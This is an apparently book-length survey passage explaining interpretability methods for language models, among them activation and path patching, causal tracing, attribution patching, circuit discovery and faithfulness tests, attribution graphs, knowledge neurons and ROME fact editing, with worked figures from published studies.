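| A OR B | 1: A appears important | 1: A appears irrelevant |

The results for B are the same. In language models, an attention head and its backup resemble an OR gate, while chains in which one component depends on another's output often behave like an AND gate.

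Heimersheim and Nanda describe an invented model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer raises the score of "Prize" when both words are present there. Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word's embedding destroys the behaviour, but when they are restored one at a time, only the neuron recovers it. A restored component carries everything that earlier layers contributed to it in the clean run, so the neuron's clean value already includes the effect of the head. Someone who ran only the restoring experiment might wrongly conclude that the neuron alone produces the behaviour.

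Like Mueller, *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) recommends combining the two directions.

### Tracing facts in GPT-2 XL

The best-known patching experiment used a different sort of corrupted run. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where a language model recalls facts. They called their method causal tracing, and it takes three runs:

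- In the clean run, GPT-2 XL reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle".
- In the corrupted run, it reads the same prompt, but the experimenters add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, the Space Needle. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings themselves, so the model usually loses the answer.
- In the restored run, the subject's embeddings are still noisy, but the experimenters reset the residual stream to its clean value at one layer and one token.

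The total effect here is how much the noise lowers the probability of the right answer, and a state's indirect effect is how much restoring that state raises the probability again.

Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 of 48 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered nearly half of that, an average indirect effect of 8.7 points. Effects were also strong in the last layers at the end of the prompt, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from the states there.

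Meng and colleagues then restored only what the MLP layers or the attention layers had added to the residual stream. At the last subject token, the effect of the MLP layers peaked at 6.6 points and the effect of the attention layers at 1.6. At the end of the prompt, attention mattered more.

Restoring a clean state at layer 5, for example, also gives every later MLP layer at that token a cleaner input. To find out how much of the effect passed through those layers, Meng and colleagues recorded the MLP outputs at that token in the corrupted run, then restored the clean state while holding the MLP outputs at their recorded values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding attention outputs fixed in the same way did not produce this pattern. The early states therefore seem to have their effect mainly through the middle MLP layers.

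This check is better evidence of recall in the MLP layers than the peak at layer 15 alone. Many names are several tokens long, and restoring only the last token's state near the input leaves the others noisy. By the middle layers, attention may have brought information from the whole name to the last token, so restoring that token's state could have a larger effect there even if the MLP layers recalled nothing.

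Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers retrieve facts about the subject and attention later copies those facts to the end of the prompt. They then tested this by editing the weights of those layers.

### How the method changes the result

Zhang and Nanda repeated the tracing experiment on 145 pairs of factual prompts. They compared adding noise with replacing each subject with a similar one of the same length in tokens, as in the example with the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Patching the MLP layers at the last subject token gave a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost disappeared with replacement. It was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they patched together.

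They do not conclude that the noise results are spurious. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, replacement gave a sharper peak than noise did. But noise can put a network into states it never encounters in ordinary use, and they found signs of this in GPT-2 small.

The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain attention heads near the end of the network, called name movers, copy the answer from earlier in the sentence. On clean prompts they put an average of 58% of their attention on the right name. When noise corrupted the second "John", they put 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" made them attend to "John" instead, in the usual way. Zhang and Nanda restored the clean activations of the heads that normally direct the name movers. This recovered the whole logit difference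 after a replacement (a patching effect of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

The amount of noise matters too. Meng and colleagues report that their findings hold under other noise settings, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly weaker noise the model can sometimes still give the right answer. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens instead of adding noise wherever a matching token exists.

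#### Probability or logit difference

Meng and colleagues measured changes in probability, which depend heavily on the starting probability. If only two answers are possible, a component that adds 2 to the logit difference can raise the probability of the correct answer from 27% to 73%, or from 98.2% to 99.8%.

The choice of metric affects how important the last subject token seems to be in processing a fact. Zhang and Nanda compared the total effect of patching MLP layers at the subject's last token with the total at its middle tokens. With replacement, the last token's total was 4.33 times as large when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect by logit difference.

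Measuring a patch's effect by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. After the second "John" became "Mary", GPT-2 small gave the original answer an average probability of only 3%, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 points. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, here a drop of 2.7 points. Patching one head known to suppress the right name lowered the probability by 2.2 points, so they detected the head only when they used logit difference.

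Logit difference also has a weakness, because a patch can increase it just by lowering the wrong answer's logit. In the example where it went from −4 to 4, a patch that damaged the model so badly that both answers had the same logit would give a logit difference of 0, and so a patching effect of 0.5. Researchers can catch this by looking at the two logits separately.

#### Single layers or windows

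In the MLP experiments, Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring layers at once. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring the layers one at a time and adding up the effects. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured the effect by probability, as in the original study, the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times higher for joint patches of 3, 5 and 10 layers than for the summed single-layer effects. Patching single layers gave only a weak peak at layer 15.

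The layers may do something together that none can do alone. Patching them together also keeps corrupted information from re-entering between the restored layers. In either case, the effect comes from the whole window, and the experiment doesn't justify attributing it to the middle layer.

### Estimating thousands of patches at once

Patching every attention head of GPT-2 XL separately at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Doing the same for single neurons in large models is infeasible. In Chinchilla 70B, it would take 2.7 billion runs for a 1,024-token prompt.

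Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, estimates all the effects together:

estimated effect = (a_clean − a_corrupted) · g

Here a is an activation and g is the gradient, which measures how fast the metric changes as each number in the activation changes. Attribution patching takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass, the calculation normally used to adjust weights in training. Nanda estimated that it would be about 30,000 times faster than activation patching for the attention heads of GPT-2 XL.

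The estimate assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate as the activation moves from its corrupted value to its clean one. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small, this was approximately true for the outputs of single heads but badly wrong for the residual stream and the first MLP layer, where a patch makes a much larger change.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two ways attribution patching can miss an important component. One occurs when attention is saturated. Suppose a head's attention to a token depends on a score, and a score of 8 gives a weight of 0.9997. Near that score, the weight changes by only about 0.0003 per unit of score. If a patch lowers the score to −8, the estimated drop in weight is 16 × 0.0003, or about 0.005, but the weight actually falls to almost zero. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using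 the gradient only for the rest of the network.

The other problem occurs when a component's effects nearly cancel out. If it adds 1.0 to the metric directly and subtracts 0.8 through later layers, its true effect is 0.2. An estimate that overstates the subtracted part by a quarter gives 1.0 − 1.0 = 0, and the component disappears from the ranking. To fix this, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through each layer in turn, which breaks up the cancellation, and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. They also recommend treating the estimates as a shortlist and checking the top candidates with real patches.

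#### Correcting the estimate

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, added the next term of the approximation:

effect ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

δ is the change in the activation, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. H would be enormous for a large activation, but the calculation needs only the product Hδ, which takes one more backward pass.

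They found that most of the error came from how the later network responds to the patch, and hardly any from the curvature of the function at the patched component. The two kinds of curvature had a correlation of only 0.04. Correcting with the local curvature alone produced errors of more than 750%, far worse than no correction.

A large change in activation can make the correction overshoot, so Zhang and Wang also divided the change into five smaller steps and corrected each. They measured the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

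| Model and task | Uncorrected | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing the right name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the right name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing the right name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

Such errors can change which components a researcher decides to study. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect on choosing the right name, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. A single correction moved it up to 12th.

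The correction hardly helps with factual recall. A later method by Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), described in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, does better, at least for effects averaged over many prompts. They noticed that attribution patching tends to misjudge a given component in the same direction from one prompt to the next. They actually patched each component on a few prompts, calculated the average error in its estimates, and corrected its estimates on other prompts by that amount. This cut the error of the average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79%. On a single prompt, where they patched a sample of components and used the results to correct the estimates for the others, the improvement was at most 26%.

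### Controls for a patching experiment

A patch may change the output just because it disturbs the network, or because it carries the finished answer from one run to the other. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tested for both. Each prompt lists three-word examples in which the first two words are unrelated and the third repeats either the first (the rule ABA) or the second (ABB), and the model has to complete a new pattern. Gemma 2-2B was right 17% of the time with one example of ABA and 99% of the time with ten.

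Earlier work had found three groups of heads for this task, which represent the words as variables, infer the rule and retrieve the answer. Wessel copied these heads' activations from runs with ten examples into runs with one, which raised accuracy on ABA from 17% to 88%. With no examples, accuracy rose from 1% to 56%, although the patch covered only 16 of the model's 208 heads.

Patching randomly chosen heads instead left accuracy below 1%, so disturbing the activations cannot by itself explain the improvement. The same prompt produced different answers depending on whether the donor run had followed ABA or ABB. Patching only the heads that retrieve the answer gave 18% accuracy, so at least some of the effect must depend on the heads that infer the rule.

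The most informative control used donor prompts with the same rule but entirely different words. Wessel copied activations from only the heads that infer the rule into prompts with one example. In Llama 3.1-8B, these donors worked as well as matching donors, with 83% accuracy on ABA in both cases. Those heads cannot have been passing on the answer, because the donor's answer was a different word. In Gemma, the mismatched donors had only 69% of the effect of matching ones, which suggests that its heads also carry some information about particular words.

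*RouteVerify* (2026) adds a check of the patching setup by copying a run's own activations back into that run, which should change nothing. It also compares each patch with a random change of the same size.

Another recent result casts doubt on many claims about single heads. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) reports the same experiment run with four random assignments of donors to prompts. Of 42 components, 21, 19, 15 and 23 had statistically significant effects in the four runs, and only 14 did in all four. Ten of the twelve unstable results were for individual heads with tiny effects, while results for whole layers and the residual stream were consistent. Repeating an experiment with new donors takes little effort, and a head that has a significant effect under only one assignment is probably not worth explaining.

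### Why a transplanted activation works

An activation contains many kinds of information at once, so one might expect a transplant from another sentence to produce nonsense. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, suggest that it works because activations have a regular structure, in which each word is tied to its role in the sentence. For "the linguist will see the student", the activation would be roughly

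h = W(linguist ⊗ subject + see ⊗ verb + student ⊗ object) + b

Each word and each role is a vector, and ⊗ multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector. W and b convert the sum into the model's activations. Replacing "linguist" with "actor" changes only the first term, and later layers can use the rest as before.

Zhang and McCoy fitted these vectors at every layer of three language models. They calculated patches by taking the activation for one sentence and changing only the term for the subject, then compared these with ordinary patches on prompts that continued "the student will be seen by the". Across layers and positions, the effects of the two kinds of patch had a correlation of at least 0.9998 in every model. However, all the sentences had the same simple structure and the researchers specified the roles in advance, so activations for ordinary text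 may not separate into terms as cleanly.

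## Tracing paths and circuits, and testing whether a circuit is right

Patching a head's activation can show that the head matters, but not which later components use its output, because the change spreads to everything after the head. Several different algorithms could involve the same important heads. To tell these algorithms apart, researchers also intervene on the connections between components, looking for a circuit, the subset of components and connections that carries out the behaviour.

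### Path patching

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching, which changes what one component (the sender) passes to another (the receiver) without changing what it passes to the rest of the model. It needs an original prompt and a new prompt that lacks the information of interest:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
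2. Run it on the original prompt again, giving the sender its value from the new prompt. Hold every other head at its original value, so that the change cannot travel through them. Let the MLP layers compute as usual.
3. Record the input that the receiver would get in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value. Let everything after the receiver compute as usual.
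5. Measure how much the output has changed.

The receiver can be the final logits or the query, key or value input to an attention head. A head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions to determine where to attend, then collects values from those positions. Patching only the query, for example, tests whether the sender affects where the head attends.

### The indirect object circuit

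Wang and colleagues used the method to explain how GPT-2 small does the name task used in the patching experiments, which has sentences such as "After Mary and John went to the office, John gave a book to". The model gives the name that occurs once a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of such sentences, and the average logit difference is 3.56. A person could get the answer by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the one left. The new prompts had three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice.

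Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, first patching each head's direct path to the logits. Patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 lowered the logit difference most, and these were the name movers. To check that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed other names through the heads' weights. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

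They then patched paths into the name movers' queries to find out why these heads attend to "Mary". This led to four S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John), and patching paths into those led to heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads:

| Class | Heads | Apparent role | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output | Patching their path to the logits lowers the logit difference |
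| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to | The same patch raises the logit difference |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers away from "John" | Patching their path to the name movers' queries moves attention to the first "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Link the second "John" to the first | Patching their path to the S-inhibition heads changes the answer |
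| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the repetition by attending to the word after the first "John" | Same as for duplicate token heads |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Mark that word as coming after "John" | Patching their path to the induction heads' keys lowers the logit difference |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over when the name movers are missing | Their direct effects grow after deletion of the name movers |

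The S-inhibition heads pass on both the name to avoid and the position to avoid, but position has the larger effect. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in these heads' outputs from altered sentences. Swapping the two names in the opening clause keeps "John" as the repeated name but moves its first occurrence. Outputs from these sentences changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". Outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions lowered it only to 2.45.

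If the model relies on detecting repetition, as the circuit suggests, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" in the middle made the model prefer the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%, while adding a sentence about John lowered that rate to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit. They also left the MLP layers unexplained, although the model cannot do the task if every MLP layer after the first is deleted.

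### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing every head outside it with its average over the three-name sentences. This changed the logit difference by 0.46, or 13%, so they put the circuit's faithfulness at 87%. But a simpler version with half as many heads (13), which left out the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. Judging by faithfulness alone would therefore favour the less complete circuit.

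The three-unit network from the start shows what can go wrong. A "circuit" containing only unit A reproduces the output perfectly, yet the network also uses B. Deleting A from both exposes the omission, because the network still works and the circuit does not. Wang and colleagues' test of completeness applies this idea to every set of heads K in the circuit:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

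F is the average logit difference, C is the circuit and M is the whole model. The gap was small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. The circuit must therefore be missing something important or represent some interactions wrongly.

To pass the minimality test, a head had to make a difference once some set of other heads had been deleted. All 26 heads passed, but the smallest effects were only about 1% of the original logit difference, and the researchers could choose a favourable set for each head. This is good evidence that every head has some effect, but it does not show that each one matters much.

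### Testing every path at once

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to test a whole set of paths together. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to a running total:

y = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input reaches the output by four paths, so they give each path its own copy of the input:

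y = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

If f₁ doesn't use f₀'s output, replacing x₃ with a different input should leave y unchanged. The test for a larger hypothesis keeps the original input on every path that is supposed to matter and puts another input on all the rest.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried this on induction, the ability to continue "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N" with "athan". In the standard account, one head marks "athan" as following "N", and a later head finds the mark and copies "athan". This account was right about the heads it named but far too simple, since its paths explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the loss of a two-layer model. Adding other paths, including some that carry information from several preceding tokens, raised this to 73.5%. One head also repeated words that had already appeared, regardless of what came before them.

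A circuit can score highly and still leave out components that contribute to the answer. If a hundred identical components decide an answer by majority vote, any 51 of them are enough to explain it, even though the other 49 also vote. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore say that their score measures sufficiency rather than completeness.

### Automated search

Finding the indirect object circuit took a long series of experiments by hand. Conmy and colleagues automated this stage in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with all the connections between heads and MLP layers and works back from the output. At each connection, it substitutes the value from a corrupted prompt and removes the connection for good if

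D(model, circuit without the connection) − D(model, circuit) < τ

D is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ, and τ is a threshold the researcher chooses. A larger τ gives a smaller circuit.

One test of ACDC used prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. To check whether a particular early head sends the starting year to a late MLP layer, ACDC gives that layer the head's output from a sentence whose year ends in 01. If the predictions barely change, ACDC removes the connection. It kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and these connections involved all five types of component in the earlier account.

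ACDC's rejection of a connection can be misleading if another connection does the same job. The algorithm can remove whichever of the two it tests first, because the second still works, but it must then keep the second. The result therefore depends on the order of testing, as Conmy and colleagues found in one of their experiments. ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. Later methods are faster because they apply attribution patching to connections. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes one such method, edge attribution patching, as well as a refinement that uses integrated gradients to find more faithful circuits.

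### Causal scrubbing

ACDC finds connections but does not explain what information passes along them. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests claims about both. The researcher draws a diagram of the proposed algorithm and matches each step to a part of the model. The method then replaces activations in every way that should make no difference if the diagram is right. It takes new values from random inputs for parts that supposedly don't matter, and from inputs that give the same result at that step for parts that supposedly compute one.

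For example, a network receives three numbers, and the hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first is above 3, part B checks whether the second is above 3, and the output depends on whether at least one check succeeds. For the input (5, 1, 7), the method could take A's activation from (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 are both above 3. It could also replace the third number with anything, since the hypothesis gives that number no role. If A in fact detects only numbers above 6, it is off for 5 but on for 8, so the swap changes the output and the hypothesis fails.

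Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The broadest claim was that three heads pass the important information to the output. Two check that the string opens correctly and has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. When the researchers scrubbed everything this claim allowed, the model kept 93% of its performance. Adding detailed claims about how the heads get their information reduced the figure to 72%, so the broad account is better supported than the details.

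A false hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing, as Redwood Research acknowledges. The test checks whether activations are interchangeable when the diagram implies they should be, but not how they encode the information.

### Disputes over faithfulness

The indirect object circuit's score of 87% depends heavily on how Wang and colleagues calculated it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes. Wang and colleagues had defined the circuit by its connections but ablated the heads outside it. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside it instead, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the whole model did. They got lower scores when they ablated with values from random sentences instead of averages, and when they ablated at every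 token position.

The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the percentage calculation. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On the real prompts, a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100% can therefore result from large errors in opposite directions.

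Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Setting components to zero removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to include the components that work this out. Replacing components with their averages over similar sentences preserves this information, so the circuit only has to choose between names. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found a clear example in prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-". Adding noise to the input of one head in GPT-2 small lowered the probability that the model continued with a number from 88.1% to 82.5%. Replacing that input with the head's input from a prompt with a different number left the probability at 88.0%. The head probably helps the model recognise that it has seen a number, so whether the head belongs in the circuit depends on whether recognising this counts as part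 of the task.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual criteria into statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the model are about equally likely to do better.
- Independence: after removal of the circuit, the remaining network's performance has no relation to the original model's.
- Minimality: every connection in the circuit matters more than connections added at random.

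| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits that researchers built into small networks | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect objects | fail | fail | fail |
| Numbers above the starting year | fail | fail | fail |

About 20% of the connections in the indirect object circuit, and half of those in the circuit for years, could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

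These failures are less damaging than they look. The equivalence test counts only whether the circuit or the model does better, not by how much, so a circuit that always had 95% of the model's logit difference would fail badly. Shi and colleagues call their strict tests idealised and stress that the published circuits are far from random. The two circuits that failed every strict test were still more faithful than most random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Removing any of the four circuits found in trained models did more damage than removing the same number of random connections from outside it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had argued that demanding an exact match would force researchers to include nearly the whole model, and that an incomplete account can still be useful.

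That is a good defence of circuits as approximations, but it does not support the stronger claim that a circuit is the complete mechanism, which Wang and colleagues had already contradicted with their own completeness test. Faithfulness scores are also hard to compare between studies that use different ablations. Another problem is whether several different circuits can pass the same tests, which networks with known mechanisms help researchers examine.

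### Attribution graphs in production models

The circuits above each explain one narrow task, mostly in small models, and their heads may do many other things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic instead traced how a model produces a single answer, using smaller parts that are easier to interpret. They applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model at the time.

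They first trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. It approximates the layers' outputs using millions of features, of which at most a few hundred are active at each token. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "say a sport". In an 18-layer research model, the largest version gave the same next token as the original on only 50% of varied prompts that the original got right without being very confident.

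To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms that make the substitute's activations and outputs match the original's exactly. They also hold attention patterns and normalisation fixed. One feature's direct effect on another is then:

effect = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two

These effects are the arrows of an attribution graph, which runs from the prompt to the answer. Pruning removes about nine tenths of the features with only about a 20% reduction in the behaviour explained.

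The graph describes the substitute model, so researchers then test it by intervening on the original. For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had separate routes for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for numbers ending in 6, the last-digit route weakened and the size route stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, getting only the last digit wrong. This is strong evidence that the two routes are at least partly separate in the original model.

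#### How well the checks agreed

Ameisen and colleagues say the interventions generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations. They also compared the predicted influence of one feature on another with the effect of deleting the earlier feature in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a good but imperfect guide to which effects are large.

In a broader check, they made the same changes in the substitute and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean their directions matched exactly. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, which makes long chains of arrows less reliable than short ones.

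The checks on individual graphs were also fairly lenient. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features, tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect, and mainly checked whether the effect was in the right direction. They also kept attention patterns fixed in the original model, so these experiments could not reveal effects that pass through changes in attention.

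Many prompts give no useful graph. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, reports satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. One reason is that the graphs don't explain why the model attends where it does. If an earlier sentence mentions "Aunt Sally" and the text now reads "Aunt", the graph only traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". Such a graph would also miss much of the indirect object circuit, because the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend. In other cases the correction terms dominate. On a scrambled request for malware, they accounted for almost all the nodes at the scrambled words, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

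#### Work since the first graphs

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* made the method available for popular open-weight models, so outside researchers could generate graphs and run the interventions themselves. Using neurons, which attracted renewed interest in 2026, offers a way to avoid the substitute. A circuit made of the model's own neurons, like the one Arora and colleagues used to control subject-verb agreement, cannot differ from the model in the way a trained substitute can. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons harder to interpret than their trained features, but Cammarata's audits suggest this disadvantage may be smaller than it seemed.

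*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses sparse features to study when GPT-2 small fails at the indirect object task. A circuit tested on average performance does little to explain these failures. The model's accuracy in this study was 79.7%, below the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues found by comparing only the two names.

AI agents can now do some of this research, but famous circuits are a poor test of their ability because an agent may remember the published circuit rather than find it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads and refers to the published work, which it wrongly credits to Anthropic.

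## Rewriting weights: knowledge neurons, ROME and the idea of stored facts

Patching can show where a model processes a mention of the Space Needle in a sentence, but not where the knowledge that the Space Needle is in Seattle is stored between runs. That knowledge must be somewhere in the weights, since the model has no other source for it. Several groups tried to identify which weights hold such facts, and tested their answers by changing those weights.

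### MLP layers as memories

About two thirds of a transformer's weights are in its MLP layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each of these layers works like a memory. Leaving out constants, a layer with n neurons computes

MLP(x) = f(x · k₁)v₁ + f(x · k₂)v₂ + … + f(x · kₙ)vₙ

Here x is the residual stream at one position and f is the nonlinear function. Each neuron's incoming weights form its key k, and its outgoing weights form its value v. The better x matches a neuron's key, the more of that neuron's value the layer adds to the stream.

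This is the ordinary formula for an MLP layer written as a sum, and *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits the transformer's inventors with noticing it first. The claims that need evidence are that the keys match something recognisable and that the values help to predict the next word.

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer language model with 65,536 MLP neurons. They chose 160 neurons at random, found the 25 pieces of training text that most activated each one, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160. Texts that activated a lower-layer neuron often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes", while those that activated an upper-layer neuron tended to share a topic, such as television shows.

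To interpret a value, Geva and colleagues multiplied it by the model's output matrix to rank every word in the vocabulary. They then checked whether the top word matched the next word in the text that most activated the neuron. It almost never did in the lower ten layers. The match rate rose to 3.5% in higher layers, which is far above the 0.0004% expected from random guesses but far below what a table of stored answers would give. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's combined top prediction was not the top prediction of any single neuron.

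Researchers were still studying this idea in 2025. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared these memories with the features of networks trained specifically to be easy to interpret, and found the memories nearly as interpretable.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind particular facts in BERT, using prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They gave each MLP neuron at the blank a score:

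score = w̄ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation, and P(αw̄) is the probability of the right answer when the activation w is set to αw̄. The integral adds up the changes in probability as α goes from 0 to 1, which raises the activation from zero to its normal value. If only that neuron changes, the total is P(w̄) − P(0), the drop in probability caused by setting the neuron to zero. For example, if "Dublin" has a probability of 0.30 normally and 0.18 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.12. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps.

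A high-scoring neuron might respond to a prompt's wording rather than the fact. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues used an average of nearly nine differently worded prompts per fact. For each prompt they kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score, and then kept only those that passed for most of the prompts, starting from a threshold of 70%. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of 36,864. The number is small partly because they adjusted the prompt threshold for each relation until the average was between two and five. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts about the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts about different relations shared only 0.09.

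Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 29.03%, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. The same changes to the most active neurons had almost no effect (−1.47% and −1.27%). The drop is expected, because the score selects neurons whose removal does damage. A test on web text provides more independent evidence. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on passages that mentioned both a fact's subject and its answer, such as Ireland and Dublin, with the answer hidden, and 0.019 on passages chosen only for mentioning the subject.

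Dai and colleagues then edited the weights to change BERT's answers. They subtracted the old answer's word embedding from the values of about four neurons and added eight times the embedding of the new one. BERT's top answer changed in 48.5% of cases and became the intended one in 34.4%. With random neurons, the figures were 4.7% and 0%. They also tried to erase a whole relation by setting the values of 20 neurons to zero. For places of birth, this raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the right words) from 1,450 to 2,996. Perplexity on other relations rose by only 1.1%.

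### ROME: a fact as an association between two vectors

Meng and colleagues also started from the idea of a memory, but they looked for facts in MLP layers rather than single neurons. Using causal tracing, they had identified the middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject's name as important, and they conjectured that any one of these layers could hold a given fact equally well.

In their account, the memory is the whole second matrix of an MLP layer, W. The key is the list of all the layer's neuron activations, and the value is the layer's entire output. A fact is then an association between two long vectors, and every neuron may have a part in it. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), rewrites one such association. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

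1. Find the key, k\*. Run the model on "Space Needle" after each of 50 short random texts, and average the neuron activations at the last token of the name. The averaging removes most of what depends on the preceding words.
2. Find the new value, v\*. Keep the weights fixed and use gradient descent to search for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the subject otherwise stays the same kind of thing.
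3. Change W so that it turns k\* into v\* and disturbs everything else as little as possible.

The last step is a least-squares problem with a constraint:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

Ŵ is the new matrix, the columns of K are the keys that the layer already stores, and the columns of V are their values. Meng and colleagues assume that W is already the best fit to these pairs. Adding a Lagrange multiplier Λ for the constraint and setting the derivative to zero then gives

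(Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, where C = KKᵀ

The change to W is therefore the column Λ times the row (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ. A column times a row is a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name. Substituting this into the constraint determines Λ:

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Nobody has a list of the keys a model stores, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from the layer's activations on Wikipedia text.

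#### A two-by-two example

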